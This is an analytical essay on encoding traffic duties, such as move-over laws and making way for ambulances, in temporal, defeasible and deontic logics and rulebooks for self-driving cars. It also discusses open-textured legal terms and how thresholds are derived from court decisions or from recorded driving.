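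Each new exception means editing a formula that somebody has already checked. The monitor also needs a truth value for every exception at every moment. If the cameras show no police officer, the engineers have to decide whether to record that as "no officer" or "unknown".

Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, use the version with "or". Their base rule requires a car at an intersection with a red light to be stopped behind the stop line. The alternative they add is that a priority vehicle is behind the car and the car crosses the stop line. They store the formula as a tree, with basic statements as leaves and logical operators as branching points, so an engineer can add an exception as a new branch without changing the rest. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*,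 a survey that Manas co-wrote, describes the approach as base rules with layers of exceptions. In its example, the base rule bans crossing a solid line, and a further layer allows a car to cross it with caution to get past a stalled vehicle. The hierarchy is only structural; Manas and Paschke did not rank the rules by importance, since they used them to monitor trajectories, not to generate them.

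Manas and Paschke's formula permits the car to cross the line for an ambulance but does not require it. A car that stays put with the ambulance behind it satisfies the formula, because it makes the first half of the "or" true. Yet they describe this behaviour as a violation in their test. To express a duty to make way, they would need a second formula with its own trigger, such as G( (*red* ∧ *ambulance_behind*) → F[0,5] *crossed* ), and would have to switch off the base rule while that trigger holds.

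The test covered only two exceptions, the ambulance and a pedestrian on the crossing while the light is green. For each, the researchers compared one trajectory that handled the exception with one that did not. The two vehicles collide in the trajectory that mishandled the ambulance, but only because the researchers kept the ambulance on its original path. Checking a rule took about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s covers 81 m. The researchers suggest running the check only when a priority vehicle or a pedestrian is present.

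### An exception created by waiting

Suppose the left lane in the fire-truck example is free for the first six seconds of the approach, and then a column of lorries fills it. The driver does nothing for six seconds, sees the lorries, and brakes from 30 to 20 m/s at 2.5 m/s². Braking takes four seconds and 100 m, and the car draws level with the truck 11 seconds into the approach, in the right lane, with lorries still alongside. The driver now claims the exception, because changing lanes would be unsafe.

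Let *p* stand for "the car is level with the truck" and *w* for "the car could start a lane change now and complete it safely". As before, *e* means that the truck is ahead or level, *l* that the car is in the left lane and *s* that its speed is at most 20 m/s. An engineer might write the exception like this:

G( *p* → ( *l* ∨ (*s* ∧ ¬*w*) ) )

This formula checks only at the moment of passing whether a lane change is possible. At second 11 a lane change isn't possible and the car is slow enough, so the trace satisfies the formula. A driver, or a planner trained to satisfy the formula, could avoid every inconvenient lane change by waiting for the gap to close.

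The repaired version looks back over the whole approach:

G( *p* → ( *l* ∨ ( *s* ∧ ¬( *e* S (*e* ∧ *w*) ) ) ) )

The new operator S, "since", means that its second statement was true at some moment up to now and its first has been true ever since. Here *e* S (*e* ∧ *w*) means that the car could have changed lanes at some point during this approach. The simpler operator "once" would be wrong, because after O(*e* ∧ *w*) becomes true, it stays true for the rest of the drive. A driver who could have moved over for one truck would then have no excuse at the next, even if the left lane was full throughout the second approach.

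| Driver | Formula that tests only at the truck | Formula that looks back |
|---|---|---|
| Changes lanes by second 4 | satisfied | satisfied |
| Waits, finds the lane blocked, slows to 20 m/s | satisfied | violated |
| Has no gap at any time, slows to 20 m/s | satisfied | satisfied |
| Has no gap at any time, stays at 30 m/s | violated | violated |

Virginia's statute places the duty on a driver who is approaching the truck, which supports the second formula, though a court could still find that formula too harsh. As written, it removes the driver's excuse if a gap exists even for an instant. Replacing *w* with G[0,2] *w* would count only gaps that stay usable for two seconds, but would add another number that is not in the statute.

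The larger problem is that *w* describes a manoeuvre that nobody made. The trace shows whether the car was in the left lane, but to determine whether it could have been there, the monitor needs the positions and speeds of all vehicles in that lane throughout the approach, and a model of how they would have reacted. Two monitors with different models can reach different verdicts on the same recording.

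Whether a lane change counts as safe can also depend on hindsight. At second 3 the left lane is empty, but a four-second change would end at second 7, among the lorries. That change would be unsafe judged by what happened, though it would have looked safe to a driver who could not yet see the lorries. The difference does not affect the verdict in this example, because a change begun by second 2 would have succeeded. In a closer case, the verdict would depend on whether the engineers chose to judge safety by the outcome or by what the driver could see.

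*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) handles excuses without a list of exceptions. It considers the rule that a car ought not to hit anyone from behind, and objects that nobody can design a controller for a duty that remains in force once a collision is unavoidable. It replaces this rule with a duty to refrain, under which the car ought not to *deliberately ensure* a collision. Once a collision is certain whatever the car does, the car cannot be ensuring it, so the duty lapses by logic alone.

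In the fire truck example, a driver who accelerates until no lane change is possible would breach a duty to refrain. A driver who only waits probably would not, because the lorries closed the gap and nothing the driver did guaranteed that they would. Both drivers would be in breach under the look-back formula, provided that someone can determine *w*.

### Rules that defeat other rules

Statutes usually state a rule and then list exceptions after the word "unless". Defeasible deontic logic keeps that structure. Its deontic operators express what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and its conclusions are defeasible, meaning that a stronger rule can override them. *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2022) uses this logic to encode the Australian state's overtaking rules. The same researchers describe the method more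 fully in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2023).

The logic starts from facts and has three types of rule:

- A strict rule (→) always holds: a motorbike is a vehicle.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something stronger opposes it: a motorbike may edge filter, which means riding past slow traffic along the edge of the road.
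- A defeater (⇝) can only block a conclusion. A rider's lack of the right class of licence blocks the conclusion that the motorbike may edge filter, without itself establishing that it may not.

A superiority relation, written ≫, records which rule takes precedence when two conflict. To establish a conclusion, the reasoner first finds a rule that supports it and whose conditions are all true. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) explains that the reasoner must then rebut each rule for the opposite conclusion. If two applicable rules conflict and neither is superior, the reasoner draws no conclusion.

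Queensland's rule 140 forbids a driver to overtake unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. With the operators spelled out, the encoding is:

```
r140:     ⇒ forbidden: overtake
r140exc:  clear_view, can_safely_overtake ⇒ permitted: overtake
r140exc ≫ r140
```

If the only fact given is that the driver has a clear view, the exception has an unmet condition, so only r140 applies and overtaking is forbidden. If the driver can also overtake safely, both rules apply, and the superiority relation makes overtaking permitted. Missing information causes less trouble here than in a temporal formula because the general rule holds unless the exception is established.

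Rule 141, on overtaking to the left of a vehicle, shows why this suits legal drafting. Its encoding has one prohibition and seven separate permissions, among them one for cyclists and one for passing a stationary vehicle. The move-over law would take the same form:

```
m1: stopped_emergency_vehicle ⇒ obligatory: change_lane
m2: stopped_emergency_vehicle, change_unsafe ⇒ permitted: not change_lane
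m3: stopped_emergency_vehicle, change_unsafe ⇒ obligatory: safe_speed
m2 ≫ m1
```

If the legislature added an exception for drivers whom an officer directs to stay in lane, an engineer could add one rule and one priority without changing these four lines. Priorities are easy to misread, however. One paper in the volume edited by Borges and colleagues ranks a rule that motorbikes may edge filter above a rule that vehicles may not, and then concludes that the vehicle may not, although that ranking gives the opposite result.

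The logic does not close the waiting loophole. Bhuiyan and colleagues take the facts from a driving simulator and use 694 predefined queries to determine which atomic propositions are true at each timestamp. One overtaking manoeuvre of 11.1 seconds has 222 timestamps. If an engineer defines *change_unsafe* by the traffic at a single timestamp, the driver who waited for the lorries still has the same excuse. To remove it, the engineer would have to include the earlier approach in the definition.

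To evaluate the encoding, the group tested 40 overtaking manoeuvres in eight scenarios. In each scenario, two manoeuvres were clearly legal or illegal and three were borderline, with values close to the framework's thresholds. Ordinary drivers and domain experts assessed the same manoeuvres and on average agreed with the framework in 84% of clear cases and 59% of borderline ones. The researchers take the lower figure as a sign that the borderline cases really were borderline.

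That is fair, but random guessing between two answers would give 50% agreement. We can therefore learn little from the framework's thresholds about how people judge close cases. Even in cases meant to be obvious, about one assessment in six went against the framework. Agreement with drivers is also a substitute for the real standard, since the researchers acknowledge that only the courts can interpret the rules with authority.

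### When two duties conflict

When an ambulance comes up behind a car that can make way only by crossing a solid line to its left, the duty to make way conflicts with the duty not to cross the line. An engineer could write an exception for this pair of duties, but twelve rules form 66 pairs, and some conflicts involve three rules at once. Ranking the rules by importance avoids the need to write an exception for each combination.

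A ranking can also be wrong, as Waymo's was when clearing the way for a priority vehicle came before waiting for a school bus.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking system developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule is a function that assigns every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road. A speed limit rule might score the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule against collisions might score the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. As with robustness values, the car can then choose the smaller of two violations.

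A *rulebook* is a set of such rules ranked by a pre-order, which means that one rule may rank above another, tie with it, or have no defined order relative to it. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y*, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less.

For the ambulance, assume these scores:

| Outcome | Seconds holding up the ambulance | Seconds across the solid line |
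|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 12 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 2 | 5 |

If the rule to make way for an ambulance ranks above the rule against crossing a solid line, crossing is better than staying in lane. Crossing does worse on the line rule, but its advantage on the higher-ranked ambulance rule outweighs that. If nobody has ranked the two rules, neither outcome is better and the rulebook leaves the choice open.

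Censi and colleagues regard this openness as a strength. Authorities could fix the priorities that matter to the public, ideally through national regulation, and developers could settle the rest. They prove that adding a priority between two unranked rules never reverses a preference that the rulebook already contains. Adding a new rule, however, can change existing preferences unless the rule is ranked below all the others. A legislature that enacts a new duty towards ambulances is unlikely to want it ranked last, so developers would have to recheck how the car handles situations they had already settled.

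A ranking also reflects choices that many people would want to debate. In one of the paper's examples, a car can hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve and hit an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. Because this ranking is based on fault, the car could end up in the more harmful collision.

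Rankings and exceptions also differ in law. Under an exception, a driver who crosses the line for an ambulance has done nothing wrong, whereas under a ranked rulebook the driver has committed a violation that a more important rule outweighs. The car drives the same way in both cases, but an investigator who reads the log afterwards will find a violation only under the ranked rulebook.

### Planning with a complete ranking

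If every rule has its own rank, the comparison becomes *lexicographic*, like the ordering of words in a dictionary. The planner compares two trajectories on the top rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, built such a planner for situations in which no trajectory satisfies every rule. They rank twelve STL formulas. The vehicle's physical limits come first, avoiding collisions second, making way for a nearby ambulance third, keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead fifth, staying in lane sixth and keeping to the schedule last. With this ranking, the car will leave its lane or follow the vehicle ahead too closely if that helps it make way for an ambulance.

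The violation score for each formula is the size of its negative robustness, or zero if the trajectory satisfies the formula. If trajectories are compared in dictionary order using exact scores, a negligible difference on a higher rule can outweigh a large difference on a lower one. For example, a trajectory that scores 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower one beats a trajectory that scores 3.006 and 2. The planner therefore groups the scores into a limited number of levels, so that near-equal violations tie.

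It then packs the levels into one whole number, with separate binary digits for each rule. Suppose there are three rules: one binary digit for a collision, three for holding up the ambulance (levels 0 to 7) and two for leaving the lane (levels 0 to 3). The total cost is

32 × *collision* + 4 × *ambulance* + *lane*

Staying in lane with an ambulance level of 5 gives a penalty of 20. Crossing the line, with an ambulance level of 1 and a lane level of 3, gives a penalty of 7, so the planner crosses. The two lower rules can add at most 31, so together they can never outweigh the collision penalty of 32. All twelve formulas together need 52 binary digits. A standard optimization method can then search for the lowest penalty, whereas the usual approach solves a separate problem for each rule in turn.

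Halder and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public benchmark. Their planner took 0.38 seconds on average, while solving rule by rule took 4.9 seconds. The rule-by-rule method found no feasible solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. When it did find one, the quality was nearly identical to that of their planner's solution. Some of the failures came from the implementation, which tried random trajectories and discarded any that did worse on a higher-ranked rule than the best already found.

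In a more detailed simulation, a car waits to turn left at a busy intersection while an ambulance approaches from behind. The car moves right to let the ambulance pass, returns to its lane, and brakes hard when an impatient driver cuts in. This is sensible driving, but the published formula requires the car to shift left, so either the formula or the description of the manoeuvre is wrong.

The planner has not yet driven a real car. It plans only three seconds ahead, which is 90 m at 30 m/s, so it could not consider a lane change for a fire truck 300 m away. It also takes 0.38 seconds to compute a plan, longer than the 0.2-second interval at which the simulated car updates its plan. Halder and colleagues intend it as a fallback for when ordinary planning finds no lawful trajectory, and want a human operator or an automated checker to approve each deliberate violation in advance.

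### Duties that arise from a breach

Some duties, which logicians call *contrary-to-duty obligations*, apply only because a driver has already broken another duty. A driverless car that has stopped among the engines at a fire scene should have stayed out, but it still has to do something now. Virginia's move-over law does not cover this case because it binds approaching drivers. An officer's directions would normally settle the matter, but the car needs a default until someone gives them. Perhaps it should leave the way it came, or perhaps it should stand still so the crews can work around it.

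The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties are surprisingly hard to write in logic. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. A version for the fire scene, assuming that standing still is the right default, has four statements:

1. The car ought to stay out of the scene: Ought(¬*in*).
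2. It ought to be that, if the car stays out, it keeps moving: Ought(¬*in* → *moving*).
3. If the car is in the scene, it ought not to keep moving: *in* → Ought(¬*moving*).
4. The car is in the scene: *in*.

The four statements are reasonable and seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. But in standard deontic logic, the first two imply Ought(*moving*), because whatever follows from what ought to be the case also ought to be the case. The last two imply Ought(¬*moving*). The logic does not allow both, so the four statements are inconsistent in it.

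Rewriting the second or third statement avoids the contradiction only by making that rule empty. If the third becomes Ought(*in* → ¬*moving*), it follows from the first alone, because any car that stays out satisfies it vacuously. By the same reasoning, the first statement also implies Ought(*in* → *accelerate*). If the second becomes ¬*in* → Ought(*moving*), it is true merely because the car is in the scene.

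Plain temporal logic has no "ought", so it avoids the puzzle, but it provides no guidance after the breach. Once the car enters, the formula G ¬*in* is false whatever the car does next. The result is "violated" whether the car backs out within ten seconds or blocks the engines for half an hour.

An engineer could add a rule for leaving, such as G(*in* → F[0,60] ¬*in*), which gives the car a minute to get out. Joining this rule to G ¬*in* with "and" adds nothing, because any trace that satisfies G ¬*in* also satisfies the new rule. The engineer has to check the two formulas separately and specify, outside the logic, that the new rule is a fallback for G ¬*in*.

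Standard robustness values do not solve this either, because they keep only the worst moment. A car that went 5 m into the scene scores −5 however soon it leaves. Halder and colleagues had the same problem with lane keeping. Once the car was out of its lane, trajectories that turned back towards the lane could score the same as those that did not. They therefore combined the size of a violation with its duration, and in the intersection simulation the car then returned quickly to its lane. When they scored duration alone, the car drove off the road and did not come back.

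A combined score rewards the car for ending a violation early. It cannot represent a secondary duty to do something different, such as standing still at a fire scene, where the quickest way out may be over the hoses.

Defeasible deontic logic has an operator for this purpose, written ⊗. *a* ⊗ *b* means that *a* is obligatory and that, if the facts show *a* has failed, *b* becomes obligatory. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) tests the operator on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a nine-cell grid. The rule is "not in the centre cell ⊗ leave the centre cell". When the second part applies, the planner's goal changes to the nearest legal cell.

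In one experiment, the rules changed partway through 400 runs, which left the cube in a forbidden centre cell in 152 of them. In 112 of those 152 runs, the cube had permission to be there until the change revoked it, much as firefighters might set up a cordon around a car that had stopped lawfully. The cube had left the cell by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs, or 75%.

The operator worked less well when the system misjudged where the cube was. The system's estimates of the cube's position from camera images were off by 23% of a cell's width on average. For the agent that treated the law as a hard limit, 68 of 129 duties to leave the centre cell (53%) arose when the cube was not in that cell. Waldner and colleagues point out that no compliance figure measures the harm from these false alarms. A car with the same fault might pull out into traffic because it wrongly judged that it had entered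 a fire scene and had to leave.

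## Open-textured words in traffic law

The move-over formula needs a figure for "safe speed". Virginia's legislature gave none, so the 20 m/s in the formula is an assumption. The statutes on conditional duties contain several similar expressions, such as "due caution" and "unreasonable or unsafe". People apply them without much trouble in ordinary cases, but their meaning leaves some possible cases unsettled. Philosophers call this open texture.

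### Cats, parks and drivers

Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher working in Britain, introduced the term "open texture" in 1945 to describe ordinary words for things. The word "cat" seems clear, but nobody has decided whether it applies to an animal that looks like a cat but grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. No definition can anticipate every such case.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea of open texture to law. His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car is one. Hart argued that an official who decides one of these unclear cases is making a choice that the rule does not dictate. Lon Fuller replied that even clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. A working army truck mounted on a pedestal in the park as a memorial is certainly a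 vehicle, yet few people would think the rule forbids it.

For about a century, "driver" was one of the clearest words in traffic law. In a car with nobody at the wheel, it could mean the passenger, the manufacturer or the software. Such a car is a real case like the ones Waismann imagined. A court has to decide who the driver is before it can fine the driver, but a programmer can often ignore the question, because the car has to follow a rule such as keeping right whoever its driver is.

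Open texture is easy to confuse with three other features of legal language:

- **Ambiguity** means that a text has two or more distinct readings. In "school buses and ambulances with flashing lights", the lights may be a condition for both vehicles or only for the ambulances. Redrafting removes the problem.
- **Vagueness** means that a word has no sharp boundary in everyday use. "Walking pace" is vague, and a legislature could end the vagueness by writing "7 km/h". Waismann held that more exact rules can cure vagueness but not open texture, because every new rule consists of words that will meet surprises of their own.
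- **Delegation** is a choice. A legislature that knows any single speed would be wrong in fog may write "safe speed" and leave the decision to the courts. Hart thought this often wise, since lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not settled what they would want in the ones they fail to foresee.

One phrase can have several of these features. "Safe speed" is vague and delegates a decision, and it is open-textured as well.

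### Four phrases from the Virginia statutes

The difficult phrases in Virginia's two duties towards emergency vehicles resist formalization for different reasons.

| Phrase | Why it resists | What an engineer would need |
|---|---|---|
| "safe speed" | It depends on which hazards a driver must allow for | A decision about the hazards; physics then gives a speed |
| "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit" | It compares the manoeuvre with faster ones that nobody made | A model of the alternatives and an acceptable level of risk |
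| "unreasonable or unsafe" | "Unsafe" calls for a prediction, "unreasonable" for a weighing of costs | A prediction model and a view on which costs count |
| "due caution" | It describes a manner of driving | A measurable substitute, such as speed or distance |

"Safe speed" looks the easiest to define, because speed is a number. Dutch law requires drivers always to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear, and this rule could serve as a definition. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 m/s², a car travelling at *v* m/s needs *v* + *v*²/12 metres to stop. At 30 m/s that is 105 m. The car in the example has 300 m of clear lane ahead, so it need not slow down under this rule.

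The danger beside a fire truck, however, is that a firefighter will step into the lane when the car is already close. If drivers must be able to stop for someone who steps out 40 m ahead, they can drive at most 16.7 m/s. If the distance is 20 m, the same physics limits them to 10.6 m/s. The statute does not specify how careless a firefighter the driver must allow for, and no sensor can measure that.

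The duty to pull aside "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit" raises the same problem as deciding whether a driver could have changed lanes earlier. A monitor has to compute the fastest manoeuvre that was available and compare it with the one in the trace. Much of this is engineering, but the phrase also depends on an unstated judgement about how much risk is acceptable, because a car can nearly always reach the kerb a second sooner by forcing its way in.

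"Unreasonable" is broader than "unsafe". If the driver's exit is 200 m beyond the fire truck, moving left may be safe but would make the driver miss the exit. A court might call that lane change unreasonable, or it might say the driver should take the next exit. Predicting the traffic better does not help answer this question.

Of these terms, "due caution" is the least suited to a machine. For a human driver, it suggests paying attention, keeping a foot near the brake and being ready for trouble. A driving system processes every camera frame, whether or not it shows a fire truck, so either the system always drives with due caution or the phrase means something else when applied to it. The legislature never had to decide which.

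### The argument against full formalization

Put together, these difficulties yield an argument that traffic law can't be fully formalized:

1. Traffic duties contain open-textured words.
2. A full formalization must determine, for every possible situation, whether each word applies.
3. The meaning of an open-textured word does not determine this in advance.
4. A logic of rules and exceptions cannot fill the gap, because it applies only the exceptions that somebody has already written.
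5. Past court decisions cannot fill it either, because they are too few and too varied.
6. Nobody can therefore fully formalize traffic law.

Traffic duties contain some open-textured words, but fewer than duties in most other areas of law. Road users have to coordinate at speed and cannot stop to argue about principles, so legislatures mostly write concrete rules. Few Dutch traffic provisions are as open as Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act, which forbids behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic. Article 5 covers dangerous driving that no specific rule forbids. It also creates an unwritten exception to any specific rule when following it would be dangerous, so a formula for even the most exact rule in the Dutch code is provisional.

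Whether a formalization must cover every possible situation depends on its use. A court has to decide every case that comes before it, but a car only has to find one course of action that is clearly lawful. Its developer can therefore write a sufficient condition for compliance without fully defining the legal term. For example, a car that moves into an empty left lane 250 m before the fire truck has complied, whatever "safe speed" means.

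This escape fails because extreme caution is not always lawful. In 2015 police in California stopped a Google self-driving car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with traffic queued behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety, but California forbids driving so slowly as to impede the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, unless safety or the law requires it. On a motorway, a car that slows from 30 to 10 m/s beside a fire truck may satisfy any reading of "safe speed" and still endanger the people behind it. The range of clearly lawful speeds therefore has a lower limit as well as an upper one, and in heavy traffic it may be narrow.

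An open-textured word leaves some cases undecided, but most encounters on the road are routine. The undecided cases matter more to a fleet than to a person, because a fleet that covers two million miles a week will meet oddities that a single driver never sees. Even when the law has not settled a question, a legislature or regulator can settle it by enacting a number. Doing so changes the law, whereas an engineer who picks the same number is only guessing at what the law requires.

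The argument is most secure on the limits of logic. Defeasible deontic logic ranks its rules, so an engineer can add an exception in one line, but someone first has to notice that the exception is needed. If a bridge has collapsed beyond the fire truck and a firefighter is waving both hands, the missing exception can't be derived from any rule about flashing lights. If engineers instead add a general exception for "danger", the formula will contain an open-textured word that the monitor can't evaluate.

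Court decisions only partly clarify what open-textured words mean. Under Dutch law, the owner of a motor vehicle that injures a pedestrian or cyclist is liable unless the accident was due to *force majeure*, and the decisions on what counts are so diverse that they yield few clear rules. Some points are settled. For example, courts almost never accept *force majeure* if the victim was under 14, even when the child ran into the road without looking. Learning the rest statistically would require many largely consistent decisions and a stable list of relevant factors, which the Dutch cases do not offer.

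The conclusion therefore holds if "fully" means agreement with every decision a court might reach. It does not rule out building a car that complies in nearly every encounter, or a monitor that classifies the clear cases correctly. For either, engineers need thresholds, which they can take from legal sources or from recordings of how people drive.

### Thresholds from legal sources

The more cautious way is to take each number from court decisions, legal commentaries or official driving manuals. Maierhofer and colleagues consulted lawyers and court decisions for their German motorway rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes another attempt, in which McLachlan and others rewrite traffic law in structured English, then in Boolean logic, and draw the result as diagrams called "Lawmaps". Legal experts can then check whether the engineers'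 thresholds are defensible.

A number with a legal source is easier to defend in court, but legal sources seldom give numbers. Judges decide whether a particular driver was too fast on a particular night, usually after something has gone wrong, and a finding that 28 m/s was too fast does not establish that 24 m/s would have been acceptable. Even a number chosen after consulting legal sources can misrepresent the law. For example, the trigger speed in the German corridor formula is several times walking pace.

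Disputes over driverless cars may lead to more court decisions. California's Assembly Bill 1777 allows police to cite the manufacturer of a driverless car (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). If manufacturers contest the citations, courts will have to decide what some of these words require of a machine, but the rulings will come slowly and cover only situations that an officer saw.

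### Thresholds from recorded driving

The alternative is to measure how people drive. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made the most developed attempt in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, where they built a monitor for Chinese traffic law. They reject driving manuals as a basis for finding violations. They also consider thresholds from theoretical safety models too strict for enforcement, because it is hard to blame a driver for failing to satisfy a model when nothing has happened.

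Their monitor checks a rule only while its trigger holds. It arranges the rules in layers, because driving over a lane line is part of changing lanes, which is part of overtaking. They interpret vague words using two principles. "No Crashes" means the manoeuvre keeps a safe distance or time from other vehicles. "No Changes" means it does not make another vehicle change its behaviour. They count a vehicle as disturbed if it leaves the zone in which cars normally wander within their lane, or if it brakes harder than 0.7 m/s². That figure comes from a United Nations braking regulation, under which brake lights should stay off at lower decelerations.

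Drone recordings of congested Chinese motorways and of four city intersections gave them these thresholds:

| Words of the law | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Not driving "over or on the dividing line" | At most 6 s on the line |
| Not impeding the vehicle ahead when changing lanes | At least 1.8 s to collision |
| Not impeding the vehicle behind in the new lane | A distance that depends on the difference in speed |
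| Not interfering with oncoming traffic when turning left | At least 3.4 s between arrivals at the crossing point |

The six seconds come from 1,753 complete lane changes, 99.04% of which took no longer than that to cross the line. The distance to the vehicle behind took more work. The group kept 767 lane changes in which the driver behind had been driving steadily, found 33 in which that driver was clearly disturbed, and used an optimization algorithm to fit a straight line. If Δ*v* is the speed of the car changing lanes minus the speed of the vehicle behind, the required distance in metres is

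*d* = 13.6 − 3.4 Δ*v*

with a maximum of 50 m and a minimum of zero.

This formula could establish whether a lane change would have been safe, the fact that the move-over duty lacked. Suppose the car in the example wants to move left at 30 m/s and another is approaching in the left lane at 35 m/s. Then Δ*v* is −5 and the gap must be at least 30.6 m. If both are travelling at 30 m/s, 13.6 m is enough. The car behind covers that distance in under half a second, a gap most driving instructors would consider too short. The formula depends only on the difference between the speeds. This may do little harm in the slow traffic the formula came from, but it makes the formula a poor guide on a free-flowing motorway.

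The threshold for the same words has also changed. *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, used a fixed distance of 14 m and a time to collision of 2.3 s. For a vehicle approaching from behind 10 m/s faster, the 2024 formula requires 47.6 m. A gap of 20 m would have met the 2023 distance threshold but not the 2024 one, although the law had not changed.

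### What the error rates measure

Every threshold produces errors in both directions, and Yu and colleagues tested how these change as the threshold moves. A false positive is a lawful manoeuvre that the monitor reports as a violation, and a false negative is a violation that it misses. They chose these settings:

| | Gap to the vehicle behind | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 24% | 6% |
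| False positives | 160 | 9 |
| False negatives | 8 | 42 |

The lane-change threshold misses few violations but flags many lawful lane changes, while the left-turn threshold does the reverse. Yu and colleagues write that a monitor used for enforcement should tolerate few false positives, which is hard to reconcile with a false-positive rate of 24%. If that rate applies to the 767 lane changes, about 667 of them were lawful and 100 were not. The monitor would then have reported about 252 violations, of which 160, nearly two-thirds, were false.

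The errors are also measured against the two principles, since no court had judged any of the manoeuvres. Under "No Changes", the verdict depends on the driver behind. A nervous driver brakes at a gap that an aggressive one ignores, so the same lane change can be a violation in front of one and lawful in front of the other. Yu and colleagues saw this in their data, where some drivers were disturbed and others were not at the same distances and speeds. One of their examples of a violation is a left turn with a margin of 3.2 s, which is 0.2 s below the threshold.

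They also noticed that 3.4 appears both in the left-turn threshold and as the slope of the lane-change line, and take this as a sign that people accept the same time gap everywhere. Two numbers are weak evidence for this hypothesis, especially since they were obtained with such different tolerances for false positives.

For the field test, the group installed the monitor in a self-driving commercial vehicle and staged three violations at a test site on a Chinese expressway: following too closely, cutting in and driving along a lane line. The monitor detected all three. It reported the lane-line violation at second 36, exactly six seconds after the vehicle had first touched the line. Each check took about 1.3 milliseconds, while Manas and Paschke's took some 2,000 times as long. This speed and the integration into the vehicle make it practical to run such a monitor in a moving car. But the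 test took the thresholds as given and did not assess whether they are the right ones. Yu and colleagues want government agencies and other stakeholders to define the final values.

### When many drivers break the law

Basing a legal threshold on how people commonly drive makes that behaviour lawful. This was the intention for the lane line, and it seems reasonable, since nobody thinks ordinary lane changes are illegal. The approach is more troubling for rules that drivers commonly ignore.

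The Chinese recordings can be used to test this, because some of the rules already had numbers. On a motorway with two lanes in each direction, the law sets a minimum speed of 100 km/h in the left lane and requires drivers below that speed to keep at least 50 m from the vehicle ahead. The monitor found that, of the vehicles each rule applied to, 95% broke the speed rule and 84% broke the distance rule. If the law had required only a "sufficient" distance, and Yu and colleagues had set the threshold as they did for the lane line, that threshold would have been much shorter than 50 m and nearly all of those drivers would have complied.

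The speed figure also shows that exact numbers do not remove open texture. Most of the violators were stuck in congested traffic and could not have reached 100 km/h. One was driving at 55.5 km/h, 19.7 m behind the vehicle in front. Few people would call driving slowly in a jam an offence, but the formula had no exception for jams. This is the same difficulty Fuller raised with the truck on its pedestal, but here the rule contains no vague word.

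The method would fail for the fire truck. US traffic engineers have long based speed limits on the speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed. About a third of American drivers ignore move-over laws, and if that third passes at 30 m/s, the 85% figure is also 30 m/s. A "safe speed" derived this way would not require drivers to slow down. "No Changes" would not help, because a firefighter with his back to the road does not brake or swerve when a car comes too close. "No Crashes" would not help much either, because nearly every car that passes too fast does so without hitting anyone.

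How people usually drive is better evidence of the meaning of some words than of others. "Impede" and "interfere" concern what road users expect of each other, and those expectations come largely from how people usually drive. The Google car had problems because it departed from them. The duties towards firefighters and schoolchildren exist to protect them from what drivers usually do, so usual driving can't be the measure of compliance.

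Some legal systems have already rejected the average driver as a standard. When two motor vehicles collide, Dutch courts fully excuse only a driver who made no mistake. A developer could derive thresholds from how unusually careful people drive, but would first have to decide who those people are, which requires the standard that the data were meant to supply. Yu and colleagues argue that people will not accept penalties under a threshold that most drivers break. This is a good argument about human drivers, but it is weaker for a driverless fleet, because the owner can lower the speed of every car beside a fire truck with one software update.

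### Leaving a doubtful band

Engineers can also write two versions of the formula instead of choosing a single number. The strict version allows 15 m/s beside the fire truck, and the lenient one allows 25 m/s. A trace that satisfies the strict version is compliant, one that violates the lenient version is a breach, and a person decides the cases in between. Raising the speed limit makes a rule more lenient, but raising a number in the trigger has the opposite effect. A higher speed threshold in the German corridor rule makes the rule stricter because it then applies more often.

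Such a band would naturally cover the gaps in the Chinese data that disturbed some drivers but not others. If language models translate the same statute differently, that may also be a sign that one of its words needs a band.

The amount of review work depends on how often the duty arises. If a fleet passes 200 stopped emergency vehicles a week and a quarter of those encounters fall into the band, reviewing the 50 recordings is manageable. The same fleet might change lanes a million times that week, and even if only 1% of those lane changes fell into the band, there would be 10,000 recordings to review. Human review therefore suits rare conditional duties much better than everyday rules.

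The edges of the band also need justification, because it is no more obvious that 25 m/s is clearly unsafe than that 20 m/s is the limit. In the Queensland overtaking study, people disagreed with the framework in about one in six assessments of cases that the researchers had intended to be clear, so a band would have to be wide to contain most of the disagreement.

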